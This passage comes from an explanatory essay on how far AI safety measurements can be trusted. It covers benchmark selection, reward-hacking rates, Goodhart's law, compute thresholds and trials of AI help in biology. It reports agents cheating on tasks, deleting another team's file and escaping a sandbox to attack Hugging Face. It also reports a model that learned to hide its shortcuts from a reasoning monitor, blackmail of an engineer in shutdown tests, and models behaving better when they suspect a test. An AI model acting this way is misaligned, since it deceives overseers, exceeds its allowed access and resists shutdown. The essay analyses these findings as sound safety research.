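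A government considering a minimum score has a different problem. In the invented example at the start of this section, capability both raised the score and prevented accidents, so it was a confounder. Comparing models of equal capability would correctly show that the score itself had no effect on accidents.

But adjusting for capability removes part of the effect when a safety measure works by changing what a model can do. Suppose a developer deletes material on nerve agents from its training data. The model becomes less capable in chemistry, scores slightly lower on science exams and is less useful to someone planning a poisoning. Its lower capability is a mediator, like limited deployment in the earlier example about safety teams. A researcher who compared only models that were equally capable in chemistry would conclude that deleting the material achieved nothing. The same problem could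 arise when a safety measure raises capability. For example, training a model to check its work before acting could make it both more capable and less accident-prone.

When the safety measure is a late stage of training, one solution is to adjust for the model's capability before that stage, which the measure cannot have affected. Developers have this information, but outsiders usually see only the finished model. Capability benchmarks are also imperfect. MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows, while an agent's accidents may depend more on how well it uses tools, so some confounding probably remains after the adjustment.

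### Which scores reach the public?

Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that most public data on model safety come from the developers themselves. A developer can run many tests and publish only some of the results. Suppose two companies have equally safe models and run the same ten tests, and chance decides which model does better on each. Each company will win about five. If both publish only their wins, each model will look safer than the other to customers, even though all the published numbers are accurate.

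Picking the best of several attempts also inflates scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the test is. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. With ten versions, it will be about 3 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is a real improvement, and the developer can estimate how much by testing the top-scoring version again on new questions. Chatbot Arena measures what users prefer rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any benchmark.

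Researchers can make the same mistake unintentionally. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at seven models, the correlation of −0.64 would have made a striking paper. They planned each later stage after seeing earlier results, so they describe all of their analyses as exploratory.

### What can Gray Swan's cheating rates support?

An outside tester that publishes everything removes much of this selection. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to try to do this. It writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes every result. It pays for the public tests itself but, according to Faisal, also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

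The tracker's best-known figures concern reward hacking, or cheating on a task by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

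The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. A company that plans to use agents on similar tasks has good reason to avoid the models at the bottom, whatever caused their results. The order near the top is much less certain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching Astra's result at one end and Neon's at the other.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide large differences between them. A model with a 4% cheating rate might cheat in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or every time in one scenario and never in the others. The second model would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so buyers can check for this.

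Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Their overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under stricter instructions. A company that gives its agents detailed rules may therefore see much less cheating than a benchmark suggests, and the ranking of the models could also change.

Published cheating rates also leave out any cheating that goes undetected. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. If two models both cheat in 10% of runs, but a monitor catches 90% of one model's cheating and 30% of the other's, their published rates will be 9% and 3%, and the model whose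 cheating is harder to detect will look safer.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the inference to settings where the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test also escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

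But Anthropic's result is about what happens to a model that learns to cheat, while Gray Swan's ranking compares models that differ in many other ways. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions from attackers. The attack on Hugging Face shows that cheating on a test can do real damage, yet the company whose agents carried it out now has the lowest cheating rate. Its newer models may well be better, or the rate may be a poor guide to rare and serious failures, and one incident is not enough to tell which.

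Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate is 78 times as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this does not show that it is 78 times as dangerous. The harm from cheating depends on what the agent has access to and whether anyone checks its work. To test whether a higher cheating rate goes with more harm, researchers would need to know how often each model causes harm per task in ordinary use.

The existing field data fall far short of that. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and it is impossible to calculate a rate from them without the number of tasks each model performed. Even with perfect data on all 20 of Gray Swan's models, the correlation between cheating and harm would have to be stronger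 than about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

### Incidents that benchmarks may not cover

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, started from harms instead of scores. In October 2026 they published an analysis of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor. They assigned each incident to the failure most directly involved:

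| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, product design or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The paper concludes that testing models is not enough to anticipate the harms that public reports most often describe. Despite its title, it does not compare any benchmark scores with incidents, and it does not record which model or company was involved. It argues reasonably that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, but it does not measure this.

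The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers classified the incidents. They counted 146 incidents of "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to treat it as a close friend, as deployment failures. One could equally call these model behaviour, because training helps determine how a chatbot talks, and reclassifying them would raise that category's share from 15% to 26%. The researchers also counted as a deployment failure a case in which Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, though a benchmark with simulated child users might have detected the problem. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so the researchers treat these results as provisional.

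The incident data also have a selection effect, because they leave out harms that testing prevented. If benchmarks had helped developers find and fix faults that would have caused 800 more incidents, the databases would still contain 196 failures of model behaviour, and the benchmarks would look irrelevant even though they had worked.

The categories also don't show which incidents a safer model would have prevented. Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. Jiao and colleagues class this as misuse, but an image model that refused to make such pictures would have stopped it. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers blame the system's unreliability and note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Either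 a more accurate detector or a person checking the picture could have prevented the incident. Because some incidents could be prevented either way, the share that better models would prevent and the share that better deployment would prevent can add up to more than 100%.

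## Does a safety measure keep its meaning once it is rewarded?

Safety scores are easiest to trust when nobody gains much from a high one. Once a law or a large customer rewards high scores, developers will work to raise them, and some ways of doing so do little to improve safety. A score that used to predict harm well may then predict it badly, even if the researchers who checked it made no mistakes.

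### A trade-off that governments could not exploit

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. Large statistical models of the economy implied that a country could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting higher inflation.

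Lucas argued that the pattern depended on surprise. A baker who finds that bread sells for more does not know at first whether people want more bread or whether all prices are rising. The sensible guess is a bit of both, so the baker bakes somewhat more. When inflation is higher than people expected, sellers throughout the economy make the same mistake at once. Output rises, and unemployment falls. In symbols:

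output above normal = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that s is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. Output is 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation, and 1% below normal in a year with no inflation. An economist who plots these years will find that each extra point of inflation comes with an extra half per cent of output. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, the economist will predict that output stays 2% above normal. But sellers soon learn to expect 6%, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and output returns to normal.

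Policy can also change s. In Lucas's model, s is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If erratic policy triples σ², the fraction falls to 1/4, because sellers attribute most price changes to inflation. Even unexpected inflation then has only half its former effect.

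Adjusting for confounders does not solve this problem. Lucas says his objection is that the true relation after a policy differs from the true relation before it, not that either is estimated with error. He thought the models he criticized were good at short-term forecasting, but that this was no evidence they could evaluate policies.

The effect of a policy also depends on how long people expect it to last. Lucas considered a tax credit for business investment that, on average, is on for one year and then off for five. Firms would hurry to invest before it ended. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as an earlier method implied, because that method treated the credit as permanent. He thought a more realistic model would lower the ratio somewhat. A developer might likewise respond very differently to a safety test that will stay the same for ten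 years than to one the regulator replaces every year.

The Lucas critique shows that a statistical relation can change when policy does, but not that the change will be large. Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique could explain the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s. Evidence is also needed to determine how much rewarding a safety score would change its meaning.

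### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", meaning once a government tries to steer the economy with it. People now usually quote a simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

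Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide such failures into four types:

- regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest ones
- extremal: a relation that holds at ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones
- causal: an intervention changes the causal link between the score and the goal
- adversarial: someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure

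The causal type has three forms, which differ in where the intervention happens. One is metric manipulation, in which someone changes only the score, like a teacher who alters exam grades. Another is intermediary intervention, in which someone changes a step between the goal and the score. For example, a model that understands danger will decline dangerous requests, which raises its score. Training the model to decline any request containing the word "poison" would also raise the score, but without giving it any understanding of danger.

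In the remaining form, a policy intervenes on a shared cause. Suppose that capability raises both a model's safety score and its actual safety, and that a regulator makes every developer reach the same high level of capability. The policy may make all the models safer, but it also makes the score less useful for comparing their safety, because the remaining differences in score come from other things.

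Manheim and Garrabrant treat a developer's gaming of a rule as adversarial, since the developer and the regulator want different things. They call it a cobra effect when the regulator's own reward causes the gaming. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. Such gaming often works through metric manipulation, so the causal and adversarial types overlap.

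*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from pursuing a target depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how often that gap is very large. Pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law, and harms it in the strong form. The law is sometimes quoted as though every target were useless, but this result doesn't support that reading.

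A few scores that greatly overstate safety can mislead a buyer more than random error in every score, as an invented example shows. A buyer chooses the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 models, whose true safety has a standard deviation of 10 points. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen models will be about 19 points safer than average. If the scores instead have no random error, but ten of the models use a trick that adds 50 points, nearly all the chosen models will be ones that used the trick, and the group will be barely safer than average.

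### When a prediction changes the outcome

A rewarded score and a published prediction both change what developers do. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as "performative prediction". In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed source, but in their version the source depends on the prediction rule in use, because people respond to the rule.

Suppose a regulator predicts the share of labs that will have an incident next year, and carries out more inspections when the prediction is higher. Without inspections the rate would be 40%, and each percentage point in the prediction leads to enough inspections to lower the rate by half a point:

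actual rate = 40% − 0.5 × predicted rate

If the regulator predicts 40%, the actual rate is 20%. If it then predicts 20%, there are fewer inspections and the rate rises to 30%. Updating the prediction each year brings the actual rate to 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually about 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome that results from acting on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes performative stability as a fixed point of this kind.

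Perdomo and his colleagues proved that a repeatedly updated prediction settles if the data respond weakly enough to it and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If the data respond more strongly, the prediction may never settle. For example, suppose the incident rate is 40% when the prediction is 0%, and each percentage point added to the prediction lowers the rate by a full point. A prediction that starts at 0% would then alternate between 0% and 40% forever.

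A stable prediction is little help in judging what the policy achieved. In the example, the rate would have been 40% without the inspections. But an analyst would see a forecast and an outcome that were both 26.7%, and might conclude that the inspections had made no difference.

A prediction can also be accurate without doing any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can stay well calibrated after people respond to it and still have the largest possible error. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Hackers might, for example, choose their targets from a public rating of AI labs' security, so that each lab's chance of a breach equals the chance in the rating. A rating that gives every lab a 50% chance would then be perfectly calibrated, and so would one that gives every lab 1%, but publishing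 the first would lead to 50 times as many breaches.

Using a measure can also make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites research on the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which came to fit the market better because traders used it. Similarly, engineers who adopt a safety standard as a guide could bring their work closer to what the standard measures. Rewarding a measure can therefore weaken or strengthen its link to safety, depending on what the reward leads people to do.

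### Improvement and gaming

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes between improvement and gaming in how people respond to a decision rule. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the hiring rule has caused improvement. But if good engineers merely like to contribute, the rule has caused gaming, because applicants look better without becoming more skilled.

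In their notation, the improvement from a rule f is

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

The rule encourages improvement if I(f), the treatment effect of the rule, is above zero, and gaming otherwise. A company therefore cannot tell whether its rule will lead to improvement or gaming just by showing that contributors are better engineers on average.

In their main theorem, Miller and colleagues show that any procedure that can always design a rule that causes improvement, or correctly report that none exists, can also be used to find the direction of each arrow in a causal diagram. For any two connected variables A and B, one would use the procedure to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. Such a rule exists if A causes B, but not if B causes A. Observational data generally cannot settle the direction of the arrows, so they cannot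 be enough to design good incentives either.

The theorem assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause can improve the effect. Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, and Miller and colleagues say that their result is not about hardness. The theorem rules out getting the missing causal knowledge from a correlation alone, but a regulator can get it from an experiment or from an understanding of how accidents happen.

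They also give an example in which rewarding a symptom of safety improves safety itself. Suppose that training staff makes a product safer, that a safer product gets a better score, and that a customer rewards only the score. If inflating the score and training staff are separate activities, the company will only inflate the score. But if doing both is cheaper than inflating the score alone, the company will do some of both. For instance, the tools that engineers need to prepare for a safety test may also help them find real faults. A benchmark score that doesn't itself make a product safer could therefore still be a useful target, but a regulator needs to know the developer's costs to tell whether it is.

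### How much of a higher score is real?

A small model shows how those costs matter when real work and gaming are separate activities. A developer can raise its safety score by a points through real safety work and by g points through gaming, such as training on questions very like those in the test. It earns w for each extra point. Each activity gets harder as the developer does more of it, so the developer chooses a and g to maximise

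w(a + g) − ca²/2 − kg²/2

Here c and k say how quickly the costs of real work and of gaming rise. The developer stops adding real work when the next point would cost as much as it earns, which happens when ca = w. It stops gaming when kg = w. So a = w/c and g = w/k, and the share of the improvement that is real is

a / (a + g) = k / (c + k)

If c = 4 and k = 1, only 20% of any rise in the score is real. A reward of w = 8 raises the score by 10 points, of which 2 are real. Doubling the reward doubles both the total rise and the real part, so the real share stays at 20%.

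The reward still raises real safety by 2 points here, though it would be a mistake to think the rise was 10. Gaming may also do damage, for example by hiding faults that engineers would otherwise fix. If each point of gaming removes half a point of real safety, the reward makes the model 2 points less safe overall. The reward breaks even if each point of gaming removes a quarter of a point, which is k/c.

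Differences between developers cause a further problem. Suppose that developer B is better at safety work than developer A and finds gaming harder, perhaps because its engineers object to it. Both earn 8 per point:

| | c | k | Real improvement | Gaming | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Developer B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Developer B achieves twice as much real improvement as Developer A, but its score rises only half as much. A customer who chooses the developer whose score rose more will choose the one that improved less.

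A legal minimum that forces developer A to raise its score by 10 points leads to the same result as paying for each point. The cheapest way to gain 10 points is still 2 of real work and 8 of gaming, which costs the developer 40, compared with 200 for real work alone.

Suppose the tester makes gaming much harder, raising k from 1 to 16. Under the legal minimum, developer A would do 8 points of real work instead of 2, and its costs would rise from 40 to 160. If developer A is instead rewarded 8 per point, it still does only 2 points of real work. Its gaming falls from 8 points to half a point, so the score becomes far more informative but the model is no safer. A regulator who protects a test from gaming should expect more real work if developers must reach a fixed score, provided the extra cost does not drive them out of the market.

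The model leaves a lot out. It treats the two activities as separate, though the same engineers often do both. All of its figures, including the value of 4 for c, are invented, and nobody has measured the costs for a real safety benchmark.

### Thresholds based on compute and revenue

Some AI laws use simple measures to decide which developers they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Developers are rewarded for staying below a threshold because they are exempt from the duties that apply above it.

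Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Compute was a reasonable guide to capability when developers used similar methods. Researchers had found that language models predict text better, in a fairly regular way, as developers add parameters, data and compute. The most expensive models to train were usually the most capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

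Better training methods weaken this link even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of such answers takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the Californian threshold. The small model will not match the large one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks that the answers cover. A rule that counts only the small model's own training leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

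Developers can also use compute to run a model instead of to train it, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and a program can check the answers. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Its training compute is the same whether it makes one attempt or 50, so the threshold does not reflect the difference.

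None of this shows that developers are deliberately avoiding thresholds, and no well-documented case is known. Developers had strong commercial reasons to adopt distillation and longer reasoning anyway, since small models are cheap to run and longer reasoning improves answers. It would therefore be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer had changed its methods for these reasons or to escape a law.

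Researchers can test for avoidance by looking for an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. For many years, French labour law imposed extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and economists found a cluster of firms just under that size. The same test is difficult for AI because few models are near the thresholds and many developers do not publish their training compute. AI developers may also have less reason to avoid the thresholds, because a developer that trains a smaller model than it wants may lose customers to its rivals, which could be much more expensive than publishing a safety framework. Heavier duties would make avoidance more attractive.

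Revenue is expensive to fake, and developers do not want to give it up. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so splitting the company does not help it stay below the revenue threshold. However, revenue mainly shows whether a developer can afford to comply. A well-funded lab could build a very capable model, sell nothing, and stay below the threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that tests and safety assessments then determine how dangerous the selected models are. A filter only has to predict which models are worth examining, so it can work without any causal link between compute and harm, just as the absence of a safety team helped the regulator in the earlier example choose which labs to audit. The threshold also spares thousands of small developers a burden that would achieve little.

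This is a good reply where the law lets errors in both directions be corrected. The AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the European Commission designate models below it. The Commission can also change the threshold. The reply is weaker where a model below the threshold gets no scrutiny, because the filter's result is then final. Even a first filter has to be updated as training methods change, or regulators will examine the wrong models.

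### A penalty that made a model quieter

Rewards can also change what a measure means within a single model. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report from October 2026, describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought hacking was declining.

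The model also became less open about the shortcuts it took. It failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number it failed to mention rose from 112 to about 459.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not act on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This makes the penalty a much more likely cause of the silence than training in general. Still, the comparison involves one small run that was not part of any released model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. The size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

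In terms of the small model above, a developer that penalises visible shortcuts rewards the AI both for taking fewer of them and for writing about them less. Writing about them less seems to have been easier to learn. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the result illustrates why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy protects the reasoning as a source of information, but it gives up a tempting way to make it look better.

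### Training on the test

Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. These tests give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models out of this behaviour, mostly using the older model Claude Sonnet 4.

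Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. A regulator who saw only the test figures would wrongly conclude that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

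The researchers then trained the model on examples less like the tests, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity to misbehave. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. It also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The two versions of the model had similar scores on the original tests but behaved differently elsewhere. An outsider would therefore have to know how a developer achieved a low rate of misbehaviour to judge how much that rate means.

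The quality of the explanations made a large difference. Anthropic had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave and why. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was about the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching principles generalises better than showing correct behaviour alone, and that doing both works best.

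These results are better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of different companies' models, because the researchers started from the same model and changed the training data. However, they come from one company's older models. The audits are also tests, so the experiments show that some training carries over from one kind of test to another, but they do not measure harm in ordinary use.

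### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Recent frontier models often infer that they may be in a test, and evaluators cannot always tell when this happens. This ability, called evaluation awareness, limits what tests can show about ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as likely tests and in 10% of all others. If it classifies 90% of test runs as likely tests, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it classifies only 5% of ordinary tasks that way, its rate in ordinary use will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not reduce the gap between the two rates.

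A model that behaves equally well whether or not it is being tested will have an accurate score even if it recognises every test. However, rewarding good test results could encourage models to behave well only when they recognise a test, since that is one way to get a good result. Kutasov and colleagues removed one source of recognition by using models trained on text collected before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have read about the scenario, although they might still have found it artificial.

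### When a measure survives

A measure keeps more of its meaning when it is hard to game. The simplest way to make gaming harder is to hide the questions, as Gray Swan does with its tests for cheating. But hidden questions can leak, and a developer that submits many versions of a model can learn from the scores which changes help, so the protection weakens each time the tester reuses the questions.

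Varying the test makes it harder to game. Suppose a regulator has 100 tests and chooses five at random after a developer submits its model. A trick that works on only one test has a 5% chance of helping. The developer can game all 100, but at some point it takes less work to make the model safer.

A regulator can publish the rule and keep the questions secret, so secrecy need not conflict with Lucas's view that people's responses to a policy are predictable only when they understand it. Drivers, for example, know what a driving test covers and what counts as a failure, but not which route the examiner will choose.

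Evaluators can also use new questions to estimate how much gaming has taken place. If a model's score rises by 10 points on the published test but only 2 points on an equally difficult new version, about 8 of the 10 points did not carry over. Some of those 8 points may come from gaming, and some may come from honest work that happened to fit the old questions. The 2-point gain is a better guide to how the model will behave on tasks nobody prepared it for, provided it behaves on the new test as it would in real work.

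Finally, a rewarded measure keeps its meaning better when it is close to the harm. A company can write a safety policy in a week without changing anything else, but it cannot easily hide a death or a serious injury from everyone outside the company. The Californian study of random workplace inspections relied on compensation claims for a similar reason.

Counts of harm can also change for other reasons, such as a new duty to report incidents. They arrive late, and the worst harms are too rare to support comparisons between developers. A regulator may have to rely on a benchmark in the meantime, but can later check whether the models that improved most on the benchmark also caused fewer injuries or losses per task.

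## What have randomised experiments shown that other figures did not?

Most of the figures discussed so far mix the effect of a practice or model with the characteristics of whoever uses it. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) separates the two by assigning the treatment at random. The most informative trials in AI have tested whether models help novices with laboratory biology, whether they speed up programmers, and how different chatbots affect loneliness.

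### What a coin toss secures

In the first invented example, safety teams seemed to prevent incidents only because labs with teams mostly had limited deployment. If a regulator had tossed a coin for each of the 200 labs to decide whether it would have a team, each group would contain about 50 labs with limited deployment and 50 with wide deployment, and both would have an incident rate of about 25%. The false benefit would disappear even if the regulator did not know that deployment matters. Causes that nobody has measured, such as the caution of managers, would balance out in the same way. In the causal diagram, the only arrow into X comes from the coin, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)) for the labs in the trial.

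Randomisation balances the groups only on average. If the regulator splits ten labs at random into two groups of five, and five of the ten deploy widely, at least four of those five will land in the same group about 20% of the time. Confidence intervals indicate how much this kind of chance imbalance could have affected a result.

The groups may also come to differ after random assignment if more people leave one than the other. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, including people who ignored the treatment. This measures the effect of offering the treatment, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. Even a flawless trial provides evidence only about the kind of participants it had. The study of Californian workplace inspections, for example, covered only firms with a single site.

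### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. One might infer that a novice with such a model could do an expert's work. Two studies from February 2026 tested parts of that inference with models released around the same time as o3.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, either with AI models or with only the internet. They report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Without models, novices got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy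 rose by a factor of about three and a half. By the same calculation, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies of 12% to 27%.

The study was only partly a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants to work with or without models on two sets of long programming and research tasks. The other ten worked on the remaining six sets and switched conditions from one task to the next. Switching compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability between participants, but the order is predictable, and ten people are a small sample from which to generalise about novices.

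On one of the randomised sets, participants gained nothing from using models, scoring 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Everyone on that set had received the key scientific paper, so the researchers suspect that models help most when people have to find such sources themselves. On several other sets, models working alone scored higher than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25.

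In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models with some of their safeguards turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a physical laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

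The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the completion rate in the group with models had been at least 20%. The trial found no significant effect, which is much weaker than finding that models had no effect.

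The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions of the trial's results by experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. A simple interval for the actual difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes the predicted gain of 15 points but not the predicted ratio of 2.25. The forecasters were wrong partly because they expected novices without AI to do better than they did.

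The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results. But they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which alone can make a group's estimates converge.

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the others. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. The researchers also analysed all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

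Dropout makes one of the more striking figures harder to interpret. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so random assignment no longer ensures that the regular attenders in the two groups are comparable. The groups did lose almost the same number of people, 13 with models and 12 without, which is reassuring.

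*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on these two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the comparison between the studies is itself observational, and they also differed in participants, length and criteria for success.

### Later trials in biology

Evidence on plans still looks different from evidence on physical work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. Without a comparison group, the second finding would be weak evidence of the model's effect, since more than half of Hong and colleagues' internet-only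 group grew cells.

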